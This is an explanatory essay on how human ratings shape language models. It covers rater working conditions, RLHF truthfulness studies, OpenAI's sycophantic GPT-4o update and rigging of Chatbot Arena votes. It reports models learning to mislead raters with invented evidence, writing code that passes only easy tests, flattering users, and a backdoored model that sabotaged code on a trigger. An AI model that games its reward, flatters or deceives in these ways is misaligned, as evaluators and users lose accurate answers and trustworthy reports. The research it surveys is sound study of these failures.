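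Mercor started in 2023 as a recruitment platform and turned to training data when AI developers asked for help finding professionals. In July 2026 it claimed annualised revenue of $2 billion, twice the figure of four months earlier. Outlook Business reports that contractors receive 60–70% of what Mercor bills, or more than $4 million a day. In November 2026, Foody (2026), who runs Mercor, announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion.

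Most of the money has come from developers of general-purpose models. The technology news site The Information reported that they supplied about 91% of Mercor's $614 million revenue in the first half of 2026, according to a Chinese summary by 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂*. So the founders could be right both that the industry would grow and that alignment researchers alone would not support a large company.

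Vendors now sell the expertise that was hard to find in 2022. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes recruiters offering attorneys that rate. Outlier, a platform owned by Scale, advertises up to $180 an hour for doctors in the United States and up to $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines, according to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026). Actual earnings depend on how much work people get and how much of their time is paid. AI companies have also kept hiring their own specialists in buying data. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, circe, a researcher who trains language models, writes that these specialists' salaries exceed $300,000 a year.

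Vendors' revenue doesn't show how many comparisons developers still buy, because it also comes from model answers, rubrics, tests and, increasingly, simulated software in which a model can practise a task without a rater. Foody, who sells specialised knowledge, expects demand for it to grow as models improve. circe argues that labelling makes itself unnecessary, because a model that has learned a skill from people can then generate training data for it far more cheaply. Both may be right, since total demand can grow while demand for each particular kind of task disappears, which would fit how many raters describe their work.

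### What raters report

AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025, and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. AWU-CWA is the Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, and TechEquity is an advocacy group. They tried the questionnaire out on union members, then posted it on social media and circulated it through workers' networks. The respondents named 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale and Welocalize, and reported a median wage of $15 an hour. Several answers concern conditions that could affect labels:

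| Condition | What respondents reported |
|---|---|
| Time limits | 69% had a target time for each task; more than half of these said it was often too short for accurate work |
| Criteria | 86% found the standards for staying in good standing somewhat or very unclear |
| Training | 36% called their training ineffective; 46% got tasks they weren't adequately trained for several times a week or more |
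| Unpaid preparation | 26% got no pay for training, and 53% none for qualification tests |
| Suspension | 31% had experienced a suspension, and 88% of these went unpaid during it |

Alphabet Workers Union's *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025) reports that 87% of respondents regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. But the breakdown in the full report adds up to 83%, including the 37% who said this happened sometimes, meaning at least once a month.

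The survey can't show how common these conditions are among raters. Some respondents also moderated social media or wrote technical documents, which are different jobs from judging a model's answers. People with a grievance have more reason to fill in a union's questionnaire, and people who know no other raters are less likely to see it. A European project described in WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* avoided part of this sampling problem by distributing its survey as a small task on the platforms. More than 5,000 people completed it, many of them highly educated. That method reaches raters who belong to no network, but it would still miss anyone who had quit or lost their account.

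The interviews help explain how a work rule might spoil a label. A Telus worker described having five minutes to review videos that could last three hours, with no pay for time beyond the limit. At $14 an hour, a worker who took ten minutes on such a task would effectively earn $7 an hour. A former Outlier worker had five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. On some of Outlier's projects, a task that ran past its maximum time expired and paid nothing.

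Such limits give raters a reason to skip looking up facts, which is often the slowest part of the job. One GlobalLogic rater said that supervisors told raters to ask Gemini, Google's own model, about anything they didn't know, because independent research took too long. Google had previously encouraged raters to skip specialised answers they lacked the expertise to judge, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater who understands only the writing in a medical answer would then rate it without judging its medical accuracy.

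Workers on the newer platforms for experts also report time pressure. In 2026, the Turkish news site Bianet interviewed a communications specialist it calls Victoria. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time for each task, withheld pay for tasks that ran over, and tripled the number of workers. Her billed hours fell from twenty a week to a total of three over her last two weeks. Team leaders rarely answered questions about faulty tasks or changing guidelines.

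Several raters in the union's survey complained about changing or incomplete criteria. A fact-checker in Florida described instructions that were revised three or four times in a row, and guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of unusable work. Another worker had to reach 97% accuracy using guidelines that didn't cover the full range of answers. "Accuracy" here presumably means agreement with the vendor's own reviewers, who may be less qualified than the rater. An Outlier worker with business expertise said that a reviewer without it marked their answers down. Managers advised completing more tasks to raise the average instead of appealing, because appeals took too much labour. A rater in that position has a reason to give the answer they think the reviewer will accept, even if it isn't true.

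Some projects end before raters have learned to do them well. Josh Dzieza's 2026 feature on professionals who train AI, published in Chinese by 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), follows a writer he calls Katya. On her first project at Mercor, managers did not tell her whose model she was training or what the data was for, so she had little guidance beyond the written criteria. The project stopped for good two days after she started. Her next offer came on a Sunday, and she was asked to join an introductory call 45 minutes after signing the contract. She then judged whether a chatbot had followed instructions and used a suitable tone, working until she had to sleep.

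Raters can also lose pay when they change projects. *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025), citing Business Insider, reports that Mercor ended Musen, a project with thousands of workers, in November 2025 and soon offered them places on another at $16 an hour instead of $21. Experienced raters may well leave at that point, and if the new work is similar, the vendor loses experience it could have used.

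Payment rules can affect the questions as well as the judgements. circe describes a friend who wrote mathematics problems for Outlier and marked the first wrong line in a model's solution. Writing problems paid $50 an hour, but a problem that the model solved quickly paid nothing. This encourages hard problems, as Outlier intended, but it may also encourage problems that are ambiguous or have a wrong answer key, since a model would appear to fail at those too. Other mathematicians, who were paid only $25 an hour, had to approve each problem before Outlier accepted it. Outlier eventually closed the friend's account without saying what he had done wrong.

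Claims about unpaid work have reached the courts, but the cases have not yet established what happened. Infobae reports that Scale and other defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle workers' claims over wages and expenses. The defendants deny breaking the law, and by mid-November 2026 a judge had not ruled on final approval of the settlement. Another lawsuit accuses Mercor of deducting hours before paying its contractors.

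Some raters like the work. Respondents to the union's survey, particularly those with disabilities or children to look after, valued the flexible hours. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* profiles a school social worker in Florida who earns as much from 20 hours a week at Mercor as from 40 in her regular job. Yandex, the Russian search company, pays experts much less than Mercor does but has a reputation for stability and good team leaders. Bianet also spoke to a Yandex consultant who had worked on one project for two years when the whole team learned by email that it was over.

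### Do worse conditions produce worse labels?

Poor working conditions plausibly make labels less accurate, but these accounts can't establish that because none of them compares labels made under different conditions. A rater who found five minutes too short may still have chosen the right answer, and one who was comfortable with the time limit may have missed errors without finding out. Even if a vendor's most hurried projects had the most mistakes, they might also have had the hardest questions or the least experienced raters. A UCLA Anderson Review article about a survey of more than 900 Mechanical Turk workers suggests that mistreating workers may impair the algorithms they help build, but it doesn't measure the effect.

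In the earlier experiments, extra time improved people's judgements only modestly. Having to type more led raters in the greenhouse gas study to accept more errors, so unrewarded effort does seem to matter. The bonus in that study had no clear effect, but a small prize is a poor test of what a higher wage or a secure job would do, and those raters had not spent weeks worrying that one bad score would get them suspended.

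Even a modest effect could matter after training. If a shorter time limit cut the share of raters who look up the muscle question from 40% to 30%, the true answer's share after training would fall from 69% to 8% in the earlier calculation. Nobody knows whether a real time limit would have an effect of that size, and vendors are in the best position to find out. They could randomly assign raters to five or fifteen minutes, with or without pay for overruns, and count how many known falsehoods each group accepts. Telus already grades its raters weekly on quality-control tasks, but for this test the tasks would have to include falsehoods that take longer than five minutes to check.

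## Training experiments: what human feedback does to truthfulness

A vendor could vary its time limits to learn whether hurried raters accept more falsehoods. To learn how training on raters' choices affects a model, researchers test the model before and after the training. Some have found clear gains in truthfulness and others have found losses, partly because they trained different models and measured truth in different ways.

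### Tests of truthfulness

The usual test is TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that Lin, Hilton and Evans released in 2021. They wrote the questions so that some people would answer falsely because of a common misconception. One asks what happens if you smash a mirror. GPT-3, the 2020 model from which OpenAI built InstructGPT, answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) calls such answers *imitative falsehoods*. Training a model to continue internet text rewards it for repeating what people wrongly believe, so more data and a larger model don't necessarily make its answers more truthful.

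Judges mark whether each answer is truthful and whether it is informative. "I have no comment" counts as truthful, so a model that always gave that answer would score 100% for truthfulness. With one of the standard prompts, GPT-3 gave it for 49% of the questions. The share of answers that are both truthful and informative is therefore a more useful measure than truthfulness alone.

The test has other weaknesses. It includes some questions because GPT-3 got them wrong, which puts GPT-3 at a disadvantage in comparisons. Human judges are slow, so researchers often use an automatic scorer or a multiple-choice version instead. The scorer works well on GPT-3's answers but can misjudge those of other models. The multiple-choice version tests whether a model can pick the true statement from a list, not whether it would say it unprompted. The questions have been public for five years, so newer models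 may have seen the answers in training. A model could also reject every familiar misconception and still make up other things, such as court cases.

Newer tests address some of these problems. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, uses short factual questions and marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. MASK, from 2025, tests honesty by first using a neutral question to find out what a model believes, then giving the model a reason to say something else.

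Counting declined questions separately can change which model looks better. Suppose that out of 100 questions, one model gets 60 right and 10 wrong and declines 30, while another gets 65 right and 30 wrong and declines 5. The second is more accurate but states three times as many falsehoods. Anthropic found a mild case of this with Claude Opus 5, which was more accurate than its predecessor but made up facts slightly more often.

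### InstructGPT

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rate answers for InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes how it chose them. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement with its researchers on each task. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The ranking test may have rewarded some attention to accuracy, but nothing in the screening specifically tested whether candidates could catch false statements. Raters who skipped the screening agreed with one another slightly more often than those who passed it, so the screening doesn't explain the fairly high agreement among raters.

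Raters ranked 4 to 9 answers to each prompt, and each ranking gave the reward model 6 to 36 comparisons. OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled the training data. For the final tests, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were what it really cared about. It left for later work the harder question of when a model should refuse a request.

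Truthfulness still improved. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summaries, InstructGPT made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Raters can catch these errors relatively easily because the source text is on the screen.

InstructGPT's improvement on TruthfulQA was smaller than first reported. The March 2022 preprint states that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3. The version published at NeurIPS later that year says only "more often", and its acknowledgements thank Evans and Lin for pointing out that the automatic scorer had overstated the gains. Judged by human raters, the improvements were small but statistically significant. They were a couple of percentage points smaller on the questions that had not been adversarially selected against GPT-3. The smallest InstructGPT model,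 with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

InstructGPT's gain in truthfulness on summaries and similar tasks seems to have come from demonstrations rather than comparisons. The model learned first from demonstrations and then, through reinforcement learning, from comparisons. A chart in the paper shows that the model trained on demonstrations alone made things up less often than the finished model did. Raters still preferred the finished model overall, so reinforcement learning seems to have reversed some of that gain while improving other qualities that raters liked.

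The model also sometimes gave several possible answers to a simple question that had one clear answer. OpenAI suspected that this was partly because it had told raters to reward "epistemic humility", which may have led them to reward hedging in general. The model sometimes accepted a false premise in a question, which OpenAI attributed to a lack of such questions in the training data.

### WebGPT and answers with sources

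WebGPT, which OpenAI had described a few months earlier, answered questions with the help of a text-only web browser. The model could search Bing, open links, scroll, find a phrase on a page, and quote passages. It then wrote an answer from the passages it had quoted. Raters saw those passages beside the answer and could check it against them.

Nearly all the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Contractors first used the same browser to answer about 6,000 questions, and the model learned to imitate them. They then compared pairs of the model's answers about 21,500 times. Most of the 56 contractors had a university degree. OpenAI paid them by the hour, checked their work during a paid trial, and compared their judgements with those of its researchers on about 100 tasks. Each comparison took about ten minutes, much more time than many raters in the union's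 survey had.

The full procedure asked a rater to judge how trustworthy each source was, mark how well the sources supported each claim, compare the answers on several points, and then choose the better one overall. The steps before the final choice were usually optional, and only that choice trained the reward model.

Raters judged whether a claim was common knowledge or supported by a reliable source, which is much easier than finding out whether it was true. A rater unsure about a claim on muscle and fat, for example, could check it against a quoted passage from a physiology textbook without having to search for one. Nakano and colleagues expected this to make raters more accurate and more consistent. Their raters agreed with one another 73% of the time, about as often as InstructGPT's, but the tasks were too different for this to show whether the sources helped.

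The largest model generated 64 answers to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Raters preferred these answers to the contractors' own 56% of the time. New raters, who were shown no sources, preferred them to the most popular Reddit answers 69% of the time. The first result is more informative about accuracy, because both sets of answers gave sources that raters could check. It also suggests that training the reward model on human comparisons improved the answers, since a model that only imitated the contractors would not be expected to beat them.

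On TruthfulQA, 75% of the largest WebGPT model's answers were true and 54% were both true and informative, which was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. Larger WebGPT models also gave more true and informative answers than smaller ones, but larger GPT-3 models did not. Some of the improvement came from the search engine, which tends to rank reliable pages higher, and some came from the demonstrations. Every browsing model tested on TruthfulQA was trained with comparisons, so the results can't show how much the comparisons contributed.

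Citing sources also gives a model new ways to mislead. When asked whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish, WebGPT answered that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought" and quoted a page that supported this. Nakano and colleagues warn that their training rewards a model for choosing sources that raters will find convincing, even if those sources do not fairly represent the evidence. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept a question's assumptions. Citations may also lead users to trust an answer more than they should. The researchers did not measure how often WebGPT made up details in its longer answers, because raters found subtle inventions hard to spot.

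### Losses in smaller models

In both OpenAI projects, the company chose and instructed the raters itself. Developers who train on public data have much less control over it. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2025) tested the effects of training a model on about 100,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset on which researchers agreed with crowdworkers only 63% of the time.

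The researchers trained Llama-7B and three Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each model first learned to imitate the answers that raters had chosen. The researchers then trained one copy of each by reinforcement learning, using a reward model that predicted 69% of held-out choices correctly, and another by direct preference optimisation. They tested the models before this training, after imitation, and at the end.

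Accuracy on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA fell by 25% on average. This appears to be a relative change, because Li and colleagues report another result of the same training that way. The share of immoral actions that the models failed to recognise fell from 56.8% to about 39%, which they call a 31% improvement. If so, a model that had answered 40% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly would now answer 30% correctly. Guessing among four or five options would get 20–25% right.

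Most of the loss came from the imitation step, before the models had compared any answers. A chosen answer only had to be better than the alternative, and both could be bad. In one pair that Li and colleagues examined, the question is which candy sells best in the United States. One answer is that there is a lot of candy, and the other is that the sales data isn't public. A model trained to imitate either answer learns nothing about which candy sells best and may learn to evade questions. The result is therefore stronger evidence against imitating preferred answers when both options may be bad than against training on comparisons in general.

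The models also agreed with more than 80% of stereotyped statements after training, up from less than 40% before. Li and colleagues suggest that the preference data taught the models to go along with users. That could also explain why they improved on the morality test, in which they had to say whether actions were wrong and the right answer was always yes. A model that had learned to say yes more often would look more prejudiced on one test and more moral on the other, without its ethics having improved much.

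In 2023, Sharma and colleagues traced this kind of agreeableness to preference data. In existing comparisons, raters were more likely to choose an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and selecting answers by a reward model's score sometimes produced less truthful ones. As in later tests by Shapira and colleagues, these effects did not appear in every case.

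Wen and colleagues point out that when the researchers in that work tested whether the model could fool people, they told it to do so. The test therefore showed that a model can write convincing falsehoods on request, but not that ordinary training makes models write them.

### Wrong answers that are harder to catch

Wen and colleagues tested whether training has this effect without any such instruction, using two tasks with gold labels. The first came from QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. A model received a question with two answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and had to pick one and argue for it. Three to five people working without a time limit had established the correct answer. The second task came from APPS, a set of programming problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all of a problem's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

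For the reading task, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B with two different reward models, one based on people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY passages and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. They had noticed that people usually tried only two or three simple tests on a program, so they rewarded DeepSeek-Coder-7B for passing the two easiest. This reward matched people's verdicts almost as closely as those verdicts matched one another.

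They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program in Python. Each judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which, and never saw the same question twice. Readers had three minutes and could consult the passage. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, for example $3 instead of $1.50 on the reading task.

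| Task and training reward | Change in answers approved | Raters' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Raters approved more answers after training, but the models were hardly any more accurate. The raters' false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they approved, rose by about 24 points on the reading task and 18 points on programming. Wen and colleagues calculated this rate only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise does not come from a change in which questions the model failed.

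Readers did poorly even before training. They chose the wrong one of two answers more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. An average passage has about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. Readers had three minutes, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument.

Training made the models' arguments more consistent and their invented evidence more plausible. Before training, a model might start by defending one answer and finish by defending the other, which exposed the error. In one case, a trained model made up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and a rater cited them as a reason to agree. Training also made the models' programs harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied more on their own tests. Wrong programs often passed all of those tests. On one problem,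 the trained model's program passed 27% of the full set of tests, compared with 58% for the untrained model's, but only the trained model's program fooled the rater.

Raters' effort does not explain the result. Readers used the full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the task and reward, made more mistakes after the model was trained, so a few gullible people were not responsible. When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness itself, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong outputs misled people far less often. They concluded that the models had learned to exploit people's weaknesses because the reward was flawed.

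They also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had identified almost all the bad programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on the new models. The earlier model had learned to sabotage its code when a particular trigger appeared, whereas the new models may never have represented their programs as wrong.

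### The re-examination

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, accept that people made more mistakes but question why. They had planned to build on the study, and when they ran its code they reproduced the basic pattern on the reading task, where the score from the general reward model rose while accuracy fell slightly. But the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers. The model that Wen and colleagues had started from already answered B 88.5% of the time.

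The cause was in the code, which cut each passage to fit a limit of 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the question, and it judged that 86–88% did not. GPT-4o answered more than 90% of the questions correctly when given the full passage, so it was a reasonable judge. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, with none of the passage. So in most cases the model could not work out the correct answer, and the reward model could not have recognised it.

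Training could therefore favour better arguments but not correct answers. Consistent with this, the models' accuracy went from about 52% before training to 50% afterwards, which is what guessing would give.

Chandna and colleagues then repaired the setup and trained again with the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose too. To test how much the missing text mattered, they kept the new model and its reasoning but shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near 50%. But it no longer fell during training, so the original decline must have depended partly on the older model or on its answering without reasoning first.

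The size of the gain is uncertain. A training curve in the paper's appendix starts at 36%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Many early answers reached the length limit before the model had named a choice. If these were marked wrong, part of the rise came from the model learning to finish its answers. But the final accuracy of 70% or more is well above chance, and the original model never came close to it.

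They changed only this setting. They did not train again with the task-specific reward model, although it had the same missing text, because each run took eight large processors about three days and they had little computing time. They also did not repeat the programming experiment. That experiment truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. The missing text seems less likely to explain most of the programming result, since most descriptions were complete.

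Most importantly, Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They showed that a model given the passage learns to answer correctly much more often, but they didn't measure whether its remaining mistakes had become more convincing. They describe their evidence as partial in this respect. They think that a model must learn to exploit the reward model before it can learn to exploit people. This seems too strong, because a reward model could give high scores to correct answers and to persuasive arguments, and training would then increase both.

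They agree that optimising for human approval clearly creates an incentive to mislead people. They write that this has already happened in products whose developers trained on users' reactions, of which OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4o update would be an example, and they consider it a plausible danger for future models trained on paid raters' judgements. But they object that this study provides little evidence about how often ordinary training on such judgements has that effect.

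The original authors stand by their conclusion. They reply that many training programs shorten long texts, and that companies without the computing power of OpenAI or Anthropic may have to do the same. They say they hid the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. Earlier experiments on debate between AI systems had also hidden the passage from human judges. Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had other help deciding which argument was right, and that the original paper mentioned neither the shortening nor the missing passage.

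The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the model being trained. Human raters often judge an answer without reading its source, and a reward model trained on their choices would have the same problem. But few developers would deliberately train a model to answer questions about a document while hiding most of the document from it. The study shows that a model can learn to bluff when it lacks the information to answer and the scorer can't detect the bluff. Its programming results are still reasonable evidence that rewarding a model for passing a few simple checks produces code that passes simple checks.

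### Why the results differ

Whether the raters or the reward model had access to the facts explains much of the pattern. InstructGPT's raters could compare a summary with the original text, and WebGPT's could read the quoted passages. In the repaired reading experiment, the reward model had the whole passage. Truthfulness improved in all three, though not always because of the comparisons. In the original reading experiment, the reward model could not check anything, and accuracy did not improve. HH-RLHF's raters could look things up, but the task gave them no source.

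The starting model also matters, because training on ratings can only favour true answers that the model can produce. The smallest InstructGPT model became slightly less truthful. Li and colleagues tested only models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, but they expect larger models to follow the same trend because size alone has not made models more trustworthy in other tests. The larger InstructGPT models are a reason to doubt this. The type of model may matter more than its size, since Llama 3.1 did not lose accuracy even when the passages were missing.

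The models trained in these experiments are all at least two years old, so they are a weak guide to current systems. Today's leading models contain far more knowledge and often have a search tool, and developers train them on answers that a program can check. Those changes should make truth easier to reward, but they could also make the remaining errors more persuasive. Developers have not published the test that would settle this, in which people judge otherwise identical frontier models trained with and without human ratings.

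The amount of training can change the result too. WebGPT's researchers had two ways of using their reward model, and they preferred the gentler one. Choosing the best of n answers moves a model away from its starting behaviour by a KL divergence of at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 64, this is about 3.2, whereas reinforcement learning moved the same model by about 12. Yet raters preferred the best-of-64 answers to the starting model's answers 68% of the time, and the reinforcement-learning model's answers only 58%. Over-optimisation is one possible reason. Another is that a model with 64 attempts can visit many more web pages and keep the best answer.

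Stopping training too early can also give misleading results. In the repaired reading experiment, accuracy dropped during the first 75 steps, while the model was learning the required format, and then climbed for most of the remaining 460. A researcher who had tested only those first steps would have reported that human feedback made the model less accurate.

The studies also measured different things. InstructGPT's judges read whole answers, while Li and colleagues had models choose from a list, so a model could do well on one version of TruthfulQA and badly on the other. The false positive rate that Wen and colleagues used covers only wrong answers. If a model gives fewer wrong answers, that rate can rise while people accept fewer falsehoods overall.

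The general reward model gives a rough example. Before training, about 48% of answers were wrong and raters accepted 46.7% of those, so about 22% of all answers were falsehoods that raters believed. After the original training, that share was about 35%. Only 28% of the repaired model's answers were wrong. If raters accepted 70.2% of those, as they did for the originally trained model, about 20% of all answers would be believed falsehoods. That is slightly lower than before any training, but each mistake would be much harder to catch.

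## Evidence from deployed systems and public voting

ChatGPT users rate its answers, and in April 2025 OpenAI released a model trained partly on those ratings. The model flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI published two unusually frank accounts of the episode, but they contain few numbers, and outsiders can't check most of the explanation.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

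OpenAI finished releasing the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Friday 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

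The update combined several changes, including to user feedback, memory and data freshness. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's models already learned from a mix of rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and being liked. In its early assessment, OpenAI thought the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data had probably made this worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and described thumbs data as a normal part of training, so it is unclear how much of the thumbs-based reward was new.

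Each change had looked beneficial on its own. To illustrate how that could happen with invented numbers, suppose an honest answer leads a flattering one by 0.4 points in the combined reward, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.15. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often and β = 0.1, the honest answer's share after training is 98% with none of the changes, 92% with any one of them, and 38% with all three. Someone testing the changes one at a time would see only the small drop from 98% to 92%.

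OpenAI tested the combined model, but none of its release tests specifically measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it, but the test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and usage patterns, so it measured much the same approval that the new reward had trained the model to win. Flattery that users enjoyed would have counted in the model's favour in both training and the A/B test. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

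OpenAI says its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone had found the candidate version too sycophantic, and that managers approved it because users in the A/B test came back more often. The accounts differ on how clear the warning was, but in both, a favourable A/B test outweighed it.

The flattery and the withdrawal were public, but OpenAI only inferred that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data contributed to the flattery. It has not published the weight of that reward, the test results, or a comparison between models trained with and without it. The explanation is plausible because laboratory studies show that raters sometimes prefer responses that agree with them. But other changes may have contributed more, and OpenAI saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases.

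Models would still be under pressure to please users if the thumbs reward were dropped. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* compares a release decision to a step of reinforcement learning. If a company keeps an update only when users return more often, it selects for retention, even if no training reward measures retention.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to expert testers. It also said it would block launches over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even when A/B test results looked good, and let some users opt in to early trials. It planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which might penalise flattery that people tire of. However, users who never discover that an answer was false can remain satisfied with it over the long term.

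### From anonymous votes to a ranking

Companies usually keep the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings they collect private, but Chatbot Arena, which researchers at Berkeley helped start in 2023, publishes a ranking based on its visitors' votes. The project was later renamed LMArena and is now a company called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names, and only votes cast before this count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

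Arena fits the Bradley–Terry model to these votes, but gives a score to each model where a reward model gives one to each answer. It also uses a different scale, on which the expected share of wins for a model with a lead of d points is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 100-point lead therefore means an expected win rate of 64%, and a 200-point lead means 76%. If model A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, the formula predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time, even if A and C have never been compared directly. This lets Arena rank hundreds of models without comparing every pair. One point on the reward scale used earlier equals about 174 Arena points.

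A model can gain 100 points by being right more often, explaining things better, or looking more impressive to people who don't check its answers, and the ranking doesn't distinguish between these.

### Private tests and published scores

In 2025 a dispute began over how developers used the site. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on 2 million battles and 243 models. They found that developers could test several unreleased versions of a model under code names, see the scores, and publish only the version they liked best. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. The paper's conference abstract, which does not name the company, adds that the developer with 27 versions took second place with the one it made public.

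Part of the advantage is luck. Scores in one of the researchers' own tests had margins of error of about 20 points either way. With such margins, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points above its true level. A 20-point lead implies winning only 53% of the time against an equal rival, but it can move a model up several places near the top of the table. The researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, a gap that chance alone would seldom produce.

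The researchers also simulated the gain from private testing, but their paper gives inconsistent figures, about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. Arena replied that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. It also said that the scores of the identical copies were within the expected noise. That is true, but a developer that can choose the best of many scores benefits from this noise.

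New votes correct for luck but not for real differences between the versions. Arena regards this as a benefit, since a good test should help developers find their best model, but the votes identify the version that people like most. If the versions differ in length or flattery as well as accuracy, testing 27 of them gives a developer more chances to find one that people like for its length or flattery.

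LMSYS (2024), the research group then running the site, published rules for anonymous tests of unreleased models in March 2024, although Singh and colleagues called the testing policy undisclosed. Those rules apparently did not make clear how far private testing could go, since Arena's reply promised that a future version would explicitly state that developers may test several variants. Arena also pointed out that it had only published scores for publicly available models. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found this disappointing because it did not address the cherry-picking.

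The dispute also concerned access to the site's data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 30%. When the researchers replaced 70% of a model's training examples with Arena data, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that the gain might not carry over to human votes, because the benchmark has 500 prompts and uses a language model as judge. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which submits models to the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its product.

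### Rigged and careless votes

A model's style can reveal its identity even when its name is hidden to stop people from voting for a favourite company. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Yangsibo Huang and colleagues correctly identified the model behind an answer more than 95% of the time. An attacker could then vote for a chosen model whenever it appeared. In their simulations, about a thousand votes were enough to change the rankings. They worked with Arena's developers on defences that make mass voting slower and more expensive.

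Waiting for the target model to appear is inefficient because it appears in only a small share of battles. Min and colleagues showed in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) that an attacker can also use the other battles. Because the formula estimates all scores together, a vote against a close rival can lift the target even when the target isn't shown. In their simulations, hundreds of such votes could raise a model's rank.

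Careless voting can have similar effects. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao et al., 2024) found that if 10% of votes came from apathetic or malicious people, a model could move by up to five places in the rankings. These studies show that rigging is feasible but do not establish that any developer has done it.

### Separating style from substance
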